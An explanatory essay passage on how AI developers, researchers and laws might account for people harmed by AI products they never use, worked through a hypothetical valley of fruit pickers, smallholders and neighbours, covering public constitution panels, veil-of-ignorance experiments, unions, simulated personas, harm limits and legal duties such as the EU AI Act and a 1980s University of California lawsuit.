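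Delay is harder to deal with. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* acknowledges that AI changes faster than experiments usually run. But a shorter study can miss later changes. If a French study had stopped at eight months, it would not have found that the gains disappeared.

However, some findings from testing one version should still apply to later ones. A vendor could take an earlier study's estimate of how much pay falls for a given loss of work and apply it to the workdays its new version is likely to eliminate. The result would be unreliable if AI were also taking over the pickers' other work.

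### Scattered effects and missing comparison markets

A specialized tool with known customers is fairly easy to study. General chatbots are much harder, because people in one office may use three of them, and each may affect pay by too little to detect. Even with 11,806 people, Crépon and colleagues could barely detect a spillover of 2.1 points. Detecting a spillover half that size would take roughly four times as much data.

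Researchers can still estimate the combined effect of all chatbots on an occupation or region. Developers could help by publishing how much people use their models in each. Splitting the combined effect among companies in proportion to usage would give only a crude estimate for each, because an hour of use can do far more harm in one job than in another. Researchers also need to know where data centres are to link them to their neighbours' health records, but one developer complained to Reuel and colleagues that some computing providers "will not tell you the zip code of their data center".

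A market without AI may also be impossible to find. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, warns that people in a comparison group may encounter AI through search engines and online content. Researchers then cannot observe Y(0, 0), but they can vary how much AI a market has. Suppose 30% of workers use a tool everywhere, and free subscriptions raise the figure to 60% in some randomly chosen towns. Comparing similar non-users in towns with and without the subscriptions estimates Y(0, 0.6) − Y(0, 0.3). This estimate helps decide whether to subsidize the tool further, but it doesn't measure how much harm the first 30% of adoption caused.

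Researchers can sometimes estimate the effect of treating everyone from a single market. *Causal Inference under Interference through Designed Markets* (2025) shows that this is possible when a central system allocates places by certain kinds of rules, as some school admissions systems do, but farm jobs have no such system. Another method uses the prices in one large market, but according to *Which Policy Effects Do Causal Estimators Recover?*, it assumes that no single participant has much market power. That assumption would not hold in a valley with a few big employers.

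A market can serve as a comparison until the vendor starts selling the new product there. Before the first farm subscribed, the valley's vendor could have surveyed pickers there and in other valleys where it planned to sell the tool later.

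## Speaking for people who are absent

The vendor can learn from a survey how much the valley's pickers lose, but somebody still has to decide whether to sell the tool and on what terms, and the pickers are unlikely to take part in that decision. Developers and researchers have tried several ways to represent the interests of people like them, and each depends on knowing who those people are or on trusting somebody else to speak for them.

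### Lists of indirect stakeholders

Value sensitive design begins by listing the people a system could affect, including those who will never use it. A designer could write most of the list for the valley's tool in an afternoon. The list is worth that little effort because a vendor that has listed the pickers can hardly claim later that it never thought of them.

But a list can include the right people and still be wrong about how they will be affected. Telangana's village leaders knew who transplanted the rice but did not foresee the pay cut. A list also gives one line each to people who lose their land and people who sell slightly fewer lunches. Ajmani and colleagues cite critics who think the category of indirect stakeholders is so broad that designers may neglect the most marginalized people in it.

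To study secondary stakeholders, Ajmani and colleagues interviewed three researchers, three developers, three activists and three data workers. They concluded that meaningful participation requires information, then consent, then some power over the outcome, and that their interviewees often lacked all three. One volunteer moderator knew that companies trained language models on her online community's posts, but her only choices were to put up with it or leave the community.

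Everyone in the study had worked on AI, campaigned about it or contributed data to it in the previous two years, so a picker would not have qualified. Her position is weaker than the moderator's because she has no data to withdraw. The study is good evidence that even people who help build AI have little say in it, but it can't show what absent parties want.

### Public panels that write principles

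A developer can also ask the public what a model should do. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had members of the public write a constitution for a language model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) reports that 1,002 American adults proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers removed duplicates and nonsense, turned the most widely supported statements into 75 principles, and trained a model on them. This model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. None of the tests measured effects on people outside the conversation.

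The panel matched the adult population by age, gender, income and region, but the organizers invited only people who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and had read news about it. Pilot runs without this filter had produced too much spam, so the filter was sensible, but it excluded people who had never heard of the technology and may still be affected by it. Even without the filter, if one adult in 200 worked for wages on a farm, a random sample of this size would include about five farm workers.

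*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the process is a kind of majority rule. The organizers had tried to limit this by sorting participants into groups with similar voting patterns and scoring each statement s by

score(s) = P(agree | group 1) × P(agree | group 2).

A statement needed a score of about 0.72, so it could not be included if either group strongly opposed it. But the voting produced only two groups, of 708 and 386 people, and five farm workers could not have formed a third group. The formula could also exclude a statement that protected them. If 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one agreed that AI should warn users about job losses, the statement would score 0.57 and fail, even though 83% of the voters supported it.

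The question that matters most to absent parties also went unresolved. One proposed statement put the common good above individual preferences, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare, but both failed because the two groups disagreed. The public's constitution includes an instruction to avoid harm to "the user or anyone else", but no guidance on weighing a grower's gain against a picker's loss. Unlike the public's version, Anthropic's own list, which drew partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, mentioned rights to work and to an adequate standard of living.

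Later exercises have reached more countries. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked answers to prompts that the company had chosen. Participants had to be able to read English. Their rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of a model applying OpenAI's Model Spec, and the company's internal reviewers decided which disagreements should lead to changes in the document. According to *Positive Alignment* (2026), the reviewers turned down requests for erotica and custom political content because of the risks.

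OpenAI acknowledges that the exercise collected individual preferences about particular prompts and did not necessarily consider wider social effects, which would include a fall in farm wages. Participants could write their own criteria for a good answer, but OpenAI did not show these to anyone else, so a participant who thought of farm workers could not have led others to consider them.

Asking people about their general values may work better than asking which answers they prefer. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) compared raters' reasons for preferring one answer with what other people had said AI should do in general. The raters mostly cared about direct, helpful answers, while the general statements mentioned safety and fairness much more often. A developer could ask people directly how a model should treat those who don't use it, though it could still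 ask only the people it can reach.

Companies have not given such panels much power. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) finds that efforts to democratize alignment do not seem to have been "meaningfully adopted". Austin (2026) complains in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that a handful of executives and officials still make the important decisions. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign wants community assemblies that hear from everyone a decision affects. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes a global citizens' assembly independent of AI companies and governments.

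Independence would stop a company from ignoring advice it disliked, but the group the members are drawn from matters just as much. A national panel of 1,000 would probably include nobody from the valley. If the vendor drew 15 names by lot from the valley's farms, pickers, smallholders and neighbouring households, 750 in all, it would get on average two farms, eight pickers, one smallholder and four households. That draw would still have about a 35% chance of including no smallholder, so the vendor should reserve a seat for one.

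### Choosing without knowing one's position

If absent people can't help choose the principles for an AI system, those who take part might choose as though they could turn out to be anyone. Iason Gabriel suggested in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) that people could select principles for AI this way, behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. People choosing this way might adopt a strong principle under which AI would have to benefit the world's worst-off people to count as aligned.

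Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested how people choose in practice by having 2,508 people in Britain play a tree-harvesting game. Each player had one of four fields, some with far more trees than others, and an AI assistant could add to the harvest. The participant chose whether the assistant would collect as many trees as possible, which helped the players with the best fields, or help the most disadvantaged players. Some chose before they knew which field was theirs, and the rest chose afterwards.

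| Study | Participants | Odds ratio for helping the worst-off, behind the veil |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic version | 239 | 9.3 |
| 2. Larger repeat | 890 | 2.6 |
| 3. Real-time video game | 891 | 2.2 |
| 4. Participants told that the other players were bots | 253 | 4.5 |
| 5. Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | 235 | No significant effect |

An odds ratio of 2.6 means that if half of the people who knew their field chose to help the worst-off, about 72% of those behind the veil would. The first study's figure is very imprecise, so the two large studies are the better guide.

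Many people also stuck to their choice. After the round, participants received a new field and said which principle they would choose next. In the second study, some participants who had chosen to help the worst-off would now have earned more under the other principle. In this group, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. The second round was hypothetical, so they lost no earnings by keeping it.

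This is encouraging evidence that a simple procedure can make people more protective of the worst-off. But every participant knew there were four players, so nobody was missing. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) observes that people behind the veil rarely consider that they could become a cow. A vendor's staff could similarly overlook pickers if they imagined themselves only as owners of the subscribing farms.

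The assistant in the game also only added trees, so helping one player never took away what another already had. The valley's tool makes some people poorer, and the experiments don't show how people choose in that case. The vendor could still use the method at little expense. It could give its staff the valley's full table of gains and losses and ask which terms they would accept without knowing which person in it they would be.

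### Unions, farmer organizations and advocates

A trustee, here meaning anyone with a duty to look after particular people's interests, can do more than imagine being a picker. A union official, for example, can ask pickers what they want, and the union can strike. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI.

However, unions bargain for their members, and the people who lose most may not belong to one. On the American West Coast, a 1960 agreement on mechanization protected fully registered dockworkers from layoffs but left out casual workers. In 1974 the United Farm Workers urged its members to report undocumented workers to the immigration authorities, because growers were using them to break strikes. The undocumented workers picked the same crops and needed the wages at least as much.

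Members' interests can also differ. Suppose 40 of the valley's 400 pickers would lose $15,000 each, and the farms offered the other 360 a raise in return for accepting the tool. Nine-tenths of the members would have a reason to vote for the deal. The smallholders would have a similar problem in a farmers' organization covering all the valley's farms, because the subscribers would outnumber them two to one.

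People who know a group well can still misjudge what it wants. Wang and colleagues cite research on autism in which carers and relatives pressed for medical treatment, while autistic people preferred accommodations and less stigma. Ajmani and colleagues interviewed a researcher who was building AI tools for farmers. The farmers feared the tools would disrupt how they worked. He brought in agricultural extension workers, who advise farmers, as go-betweens, and consulted the farmers at every major step. That is good practice, but an adviser to farmers is a poor choice to speak for the workers those farmers might stop hiring.

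An appointed advocate could represent pickers who have no union. Many American states have a consumer advocate who argues for households when an electricity company wants to raise its prices. A similar official could help the valley's neighbours and pickers if she had a budget and the right to see the vendor's data. But she might exaggerate. The campaigners who sued over California's tomato harvester made a claim about ruined growers that the evidence doesn't support. The vendor should not choose her or pay her directly, and the people she speaks for should be able to have her replaced.

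### Language models that play the missing people

The cheapest way to represent absent people is to have a chatbot play them. A vendor could prompt a language model to answer as a seasonal fruit picker, ask about the tool, and have a hundred answers within minutes. But the answers may reflect how outsiders imagine pickers, a problem Wang and colleagues found with other groups. When GPT-4 was prompted to answer a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, its answer mentioned being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border.

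They also found that models flatten groups, giving answers that vary less than those of real members. Training rewards a model for predicting the most likely words, so it tends towards a typical answer. In the valley, a visa holder might want a guaranteed season's work while a mother who has settled there might want a job driving the machine, and a model could easily miss one of these wishes.

Using names that suggest a person's race and sex, instead of labels such as "Black woman", made the models' answers more realistic, and making their word choices more random made the answers more varied. Neither change solved the problem, and a name doesn't indicate that someone picks fruit for a living. Today's models are far more capable than the ones in these experiments, but they may also misportray people if web text still seldom shows who wrote it.

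The evidence is stronger when models have more information about the people they represent. Earlier studies found that models could reproduce the average results of some human experiments. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model's answers to a long-running social survey matched participants' answers about 85% as well as participants matched their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later.

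This impressive result was possible because the researchers had interviewed the people first. A vendor that did the same with 40 pickers could use the model to test follow-up questions before going back to them. It could also ask a model who might be missing from its list of stakeholders, since a wrong suggestion does little damage. It shouldn't treat a simulated picker's approval as consent, because no real picker has agreed to anything.

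### Losers nobody can name in advance

Any spokesperson chosen before the tool goes on sale can speak only for people somebody has thought of. The vendor might expect pickers to lose work but fail to realize that displaced pickers will push down wages in the next valley. The workers there would have no seat on the panel and no reason to ask for one.

One answer is to include absent people when a model's principles are revised. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a country developing its own AI model should revise the model's principles regularly, with representatives of everyone affected. If a group still disagreed with a principle after discussion, the document would mark it as "contested" and print the minority's version beside the main one. A later review could adopt the minority's version. The record would also show if the same group kept losing.

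Workers in the next valley could use such a review once they noticed their pay falling. But to have a principle marked as contested, a participant has to show that the disagreement is about values rather than facts that evidence could settle. How much the tool lowers wages is a question of fact, and the workers may have no data on it. The proposal has so far been tested only in a computer simulation, where the principles stayed stable when half the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as three-quarters of the deliberating body acted in good faith. This is evidence that the process can resist sabotage, but it doesn't show whether the process overlooks people.

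### When a rule is better than a representative

A rule can protect people before anyone knows who they are. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show how to train a model under a limit on harm. In simplified form, the developer looks for the behavior that maximizes

Σ wₙUₙ, subject to Uₙ ≥ −h for every person n.

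Here Uₙ is how much person n gains or loses from the model's choices compared with random choices, wₙ is that person's weight, and h is the largest loss the rule allows. Protecting the worst-off person as far as possible is a special case of this rule. The method calculates Uₙ from each person's recorded preferences, so "every person" includes only people whose preferences are on record.

The vendor could apply the same idea to money by comparing incomes with what they were before the tool. For example, subscribing farms might have to make up any loss above $1,000 a year.

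| | If all 400 pickers lose $1,500 | If 40 pickers lose $15,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Paid to pickers | $200,000 | $560,000 |
| Paid to smallholders | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Paid to neighbouring households | $0 | $0 |
| Left for the farms | $700,000 | $340,000 |

The rule would protect the 40 pickers without anyone having to predict who they were, and a majority of their colleagues could not bargain the rule away. It could also cover workers in the next valley if they could show a loss. Some earlier veil of ignorance experiments found support for a similar compromise, which guarantees everyone a minimum and then maximizes the total.

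A rule works best when the harm is easy to measure and most people would want the same protection. The neighbours are the clearest case. The $1,000 limit would give them nothing, but limits on pumping and noise would protect every household, including one that moved in later. A vague rule is much less useful. A principle against harming anyone, for example, could forbid nearly all business advice or none of it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

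Representatives are better at finding out what people want. A smallholder might prefer a secure lease to a yearly payment, and with only 50 smallholders, the vendor could ask them all. Pickers need both a limit on losses and a representative. The limit would provide a minimum, and a union or advocate could bargain for more, such as a slower introduction of the machines or training to drive them. The limit would also have to cover pickers who had already left the valley to look for work, and somebody would have to find them.

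## Legal duties to consider absent people

A vendor can ignore a panel's advice or refuse to limit people's losses, because very few laws require it to find out whom its product harms. In the 1980s, California farm workers and small farmers persuaded a judge that a public university had such a duty, but a higher court reversed the decision. Most AI laws today protect the people an AI system makes decisions about and do little for anyone else.

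### The lawsuit against the University of California

In 1979 the California Agrarian Action Project, a group that supported small farms and the rural poor, and 19 farm workers sued the University of California over its mechanization research, such as its work on the tomato harvester. They said this research favored large agricultural businesses. They also alleged that some members of the university's governing board had improper interests in companies that benefited from the research, and that using public money to help private producers was an illegal gift.

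Eight years later the plaintiffs had only one claim left, according to the Los Angeles Times, having dropped the others or lost them before trial. That claim concerned the Hatch Act of 1887, which funds research at state agricultural stations. In 1987 Judge Raymond Marsh ordered the university to create a process that gave "consideration for each of the legislatively intended beneficiaries" when it spent this money, and "primary consideration" to the small family farmer. The university had 90 days to write a plan and then had to report to the court every year for five years.

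The university appealed, with support from the federal government and the California State Grange. The Grange is a farmers' organization, so farmers disagreed among themselves about whether the order was good for them.

In May 1989, a state appeal court reversed the judgment in *California Agrarian Action Project, Inc. v. Regents of the University of California* (Low, 1989). It applied a two-part test, under which courts follow a clear statute but, where the statute is silent, accept any reasonable reading by the agency that administers it. The Hatch Act does not mention small family farmers, and the court found it reasonable that the Department of Agriculture required stations to review each project's scientific merit but not to study who would gain or lose from it.

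The plaintiffs also relied on later statutes, including a 1977 law against running farm programs in ways that put family farms "at an unfair economic disadvantage". Low replied that Congress had backed this policy only with an annual report, and had created a separate program for research on small farms.

Neither court decided whether the harvester had done more harm than good. Low noted that the trial court never found that Hatch Act research had injured small farmers or anyone else. The trial court had ruled on facts both sides accepted, and the university acknowledged that it had no process for considering each group of beneficiaries. The reversal therefore meant only that the Hatch Act did not require the university to look for people its research might harm.

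In 2024 the US Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies in this way. A court hearing the case today would have to interpret the Hatch Act for itself, but the plaintiffs would probably still lose, because the Act doesn't describe such a process.

### What the order would have achieved

The university argued that it should choose projects on scientific merit alone, and that designing research to benefit particular groups would paralyze academic freedom. Its lawyer, Gary Morrison, warned that research would become politicized. The plaintiffs replied that the university was ignoring the purposes for which Congress had provided the money, and that research to help small farmers would be good for agriculture as a whole.

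The university's academic freedom objection is convincing against part of the order. Requiring the university to put small farmers first could influence which projects professors get money for. But requiring it to estimate who will lose from a project and publish the result leaves researchers free to go ahead. The appeal court did not rule on academic freedom, so it did not have to consider the two requirements separately.

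The order could have affected much more research than the federal government paid for. Only about $4 million of the program's $116 million a year was federal, but that money went to 528 of its 1,327 projects. The university could have avoided most of the effect by putting the federal money into a few projects for small farms and paying for mechanization research from other funds.

Pickers would have gained less than small farmers. Marsh thought Congress also wanted the research to support employment, so workers' interests counted, but they came second. The two could easily conflict, since a cheap harvester for a 20-acre farm would help the small family farmer but put her pickers out of work. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Setback for Research* called the judge's task "impossible" because a tomato harvester might benefit consumers while hurting small farmers and workers. It also noted that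 nobody in the case had defined a small family farm.

One of the plaintiffs' lawyers predicted "a very substantial change" in the university's research. A more likely result was a yearly report, which would still have been useful if it named the groups that stood to lose, though it would have come about 20 years too late to help the tomato pickers.

### Whom today's rules cover

The rules below differ in which people a company or public body must look for. The table shows how each rule would apply to the invented valley if it were in force there.

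| Rule | Picker | Neighbour | Smallholder |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 27 (from December 2027) | No | No | Only in some cases, such as when a bank's software scores her for a loan |
| ISO/IEC 42005 (voluntary) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Illinois employment law (since January 2026) | Only if AI is used in decisions about her own job | No | No |
| Environmental review (if a project needs official approval) | Rarely | Yes | Rarely |

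### The EU AI Act

Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act requires some organizations to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it, and to send the results to a regulator. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, they must identify the people and groups "likely to be affected by its use in the specific context", and the specific risks of harm to them. This could include people with no record in the system's data, since the wording does not require one.

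However, the duty applies only to certain users of systems on the Act's high-risk list. These are public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A fruit farm is none of these, and advice on machinery is not on the list. Software that chooses which workers to dismiss is on it, but a private farm using such software would only have to tell its workers about it, not assess the effects on them. Article 27 also exempts critical infrastructure, so it would not require an assessment of software that helps run the neighbours' water supply.

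Article 27 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union adopted an amendment, proposed by the Commission in November 2025, that postponed this date to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. *AI Omnibus*, by ECNL, a group that campaigns for civic freedoms, predicts that companies will rush systems that break the rules onto the market during the delay.

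The amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also lets an organization reuse parts of its data protection assessment. EDRi, a digital rights network, worries in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that this could narrow the new assessments to data protection risks. Absent parties would be the first left out, because a data protection assessment mainly covers people whose personal data an organization holds.

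Under the amendment, most of the Act also no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add health and safety requirements for AI to the EU's machinery law by August 2028. These will require the maker of a robot harvester to make sure it doesn't injure pickers, but not to consider whether it replaces them.

### The international standard

ISO/IEC 42005 (ISO, 2025) gives guidance on assessing the impact of AI systems and covers far more people than the EU's rule. Its introduction mentions environmental harm and "unwanted reductions in workforce", and it has separate headings for directly affected parties and other interested parties. The final draft defined an interested party as anyone who can affect a decision, be affected by it, or "perceive itself to be affected". That definition includes all three of those who lose out in the valley, and would include a baker who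 only fears losing a few customers. The draft also suggested that labour representatives could contribute to an assessment.

The standard is voluntary, and the law firm CMS's *ISO/IEC 42005:2025* notes that the standard does not require certification. An organization can also choose to assess only the systems it considers high-risk. The valley's vendor could decide that a tool for comparing harvesting machines was low-risk and not assess it. A picker who wanted to check the vendor's conduct against the standard would have to buy a copy from ISO for 181 Swiss francs.

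### American state laws

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the new law drops the duty of reasonable care and the annual impact assessments but keeps disclosure and record-keeping requirements. The new law covers "consequential decisions" about consumers and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

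A narrower Illinois law has been in force since January 2026. It bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate in hiring, dismissal and similar decisions, and requires them to tell workers when they use AI for such decisions. A picker could complain under this law if software rejected her because of her race, but not if her employer replaced the whole crew with a machine.

California protects people who have no connection with an AI system, but only from catastrophes. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish how they manage the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A picker's death or serious injury would count towards the 50, but her lost wages wouldn't count as property damage.

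### Environmental review

Environmental law is the main precedent for requiring decision-makers to consider outsiders. Since 1970, American federal agencies have had to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them, and the public has been able to comment. Many states have similar laws. People living near a proposed data centre may therefore be able to object to its noise and water use even without a ballot measure, if the project needs an approval that triggers a review. In 2025 the White House withdrew the government-wide rules on comments, so the details now depend more on each federal agency.

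The valley's tool would not trigger a review, because a farm needs no permit to subscribe to software. Even in a review, lost income alone does not count as an environmental effect. A California court came close to an exception in 2004, when it rejected the environmental reports for two shopping centres in Bakersfield, each with a Walmart. It ruled that the city should have considered whether the centres would drive other shops out of business and leave buildings to decay, because the decay would be environmental harm even though the shopkeepers' lost earnings were not.

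Federal environmental review law also requires an agency only to study a project's harm, and the agency may then approve the project anyway. In a 1989 case about a proposed ski resort in a national forest, the Supreme Court held that the law prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". California's law is stricter, because agencies there must also reduce significant harm where feasible.

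### Do these procedures change decisions?

There is reasonable evidence that environmental review changes some projects. In *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), a study of the Forest Service and the Army Corps of Engineers, Serge Taylor found that environmental specialists inside the agencies gained influence partly because outsiders could sue over a poor assessment. In 2016 John Ruple and Mark Capone compared companies' original proposals for oil and gas projects in western states with the versions that agencies approved. The approved versions generally did less environmental damage. Some companies may have asked for more than they wanted, so review probably explains only part of the difference.

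The White House Council on Environmental Quality found that full federal environmental reviews in the 2010s took an average of four and a half years and that their final documents averaged more than 600 pages. In 1987, Paul Culhane and colleagues checked the predictions in 29 earlier review documents. Fewer than a third of the predictions were clearly accurate, and many were too vague to test.

A right to comment also favors people who already live nearby and have time to attend meetings. Katherine Einstein, David Glick and Maxwell Palmer studied planning meetings in Massachusetts and found that only about 15% of people who commented on new housing supported it. The people who would have lived in the housing were mostly absent, and few of them could have known that a meeting concerned them. Pickers would have the same difficulty knowing that a hearing on harvesting software concerned them.

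Experience with AI rules is more limited and more discouraging. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish bias audits. In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 18 audits. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies.

Publicly traded American companies must also disclose risks that matter to investors, including risks from AI. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared these disclosures with 1,901 incidents in which AI had caused harm. In half of the incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk beforehand and did not do so in its next regular filing. Companies had disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to public information,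 democracy or the distribution of power. In one case, changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, and Google's parent company disclosed no risk of that type in its filings.

The 2% figure does not cover lost wages, but the explanation would apply to them too, because investors care about a loss to outsiders only if it could eventually cost the company money. Disclosure can still improve companies' behavior when it covers the right people. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries in American mines fell after companies had to include their safety records in financial reports.

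A law to protect the valley's pickers would have to be based on the tool's effect on their livelihoods, because the tool makes no decisions about them. It should apply to the vendor, which can foresee the combined effect of 100 farms' choices. A duty on the vendor could also reach the people who decide whether to consult outsiders. Kallina and colleagues found that these were mainly development teams, senior executives and lawyers.

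Such a law would burden small companies, and most software has no noticeable effect on anyone's wages. Lawmakers could limit it to products likely to eliminate a set share of a region's jobs in one occupation, such as 5%. The vendor would publish an estimate of the job losses before selling the product and check the estimate against payroll records a year later. Pickers or their union would need the right to challenge the estimate in court, because otherwise the vendor could report that it expected no losses.
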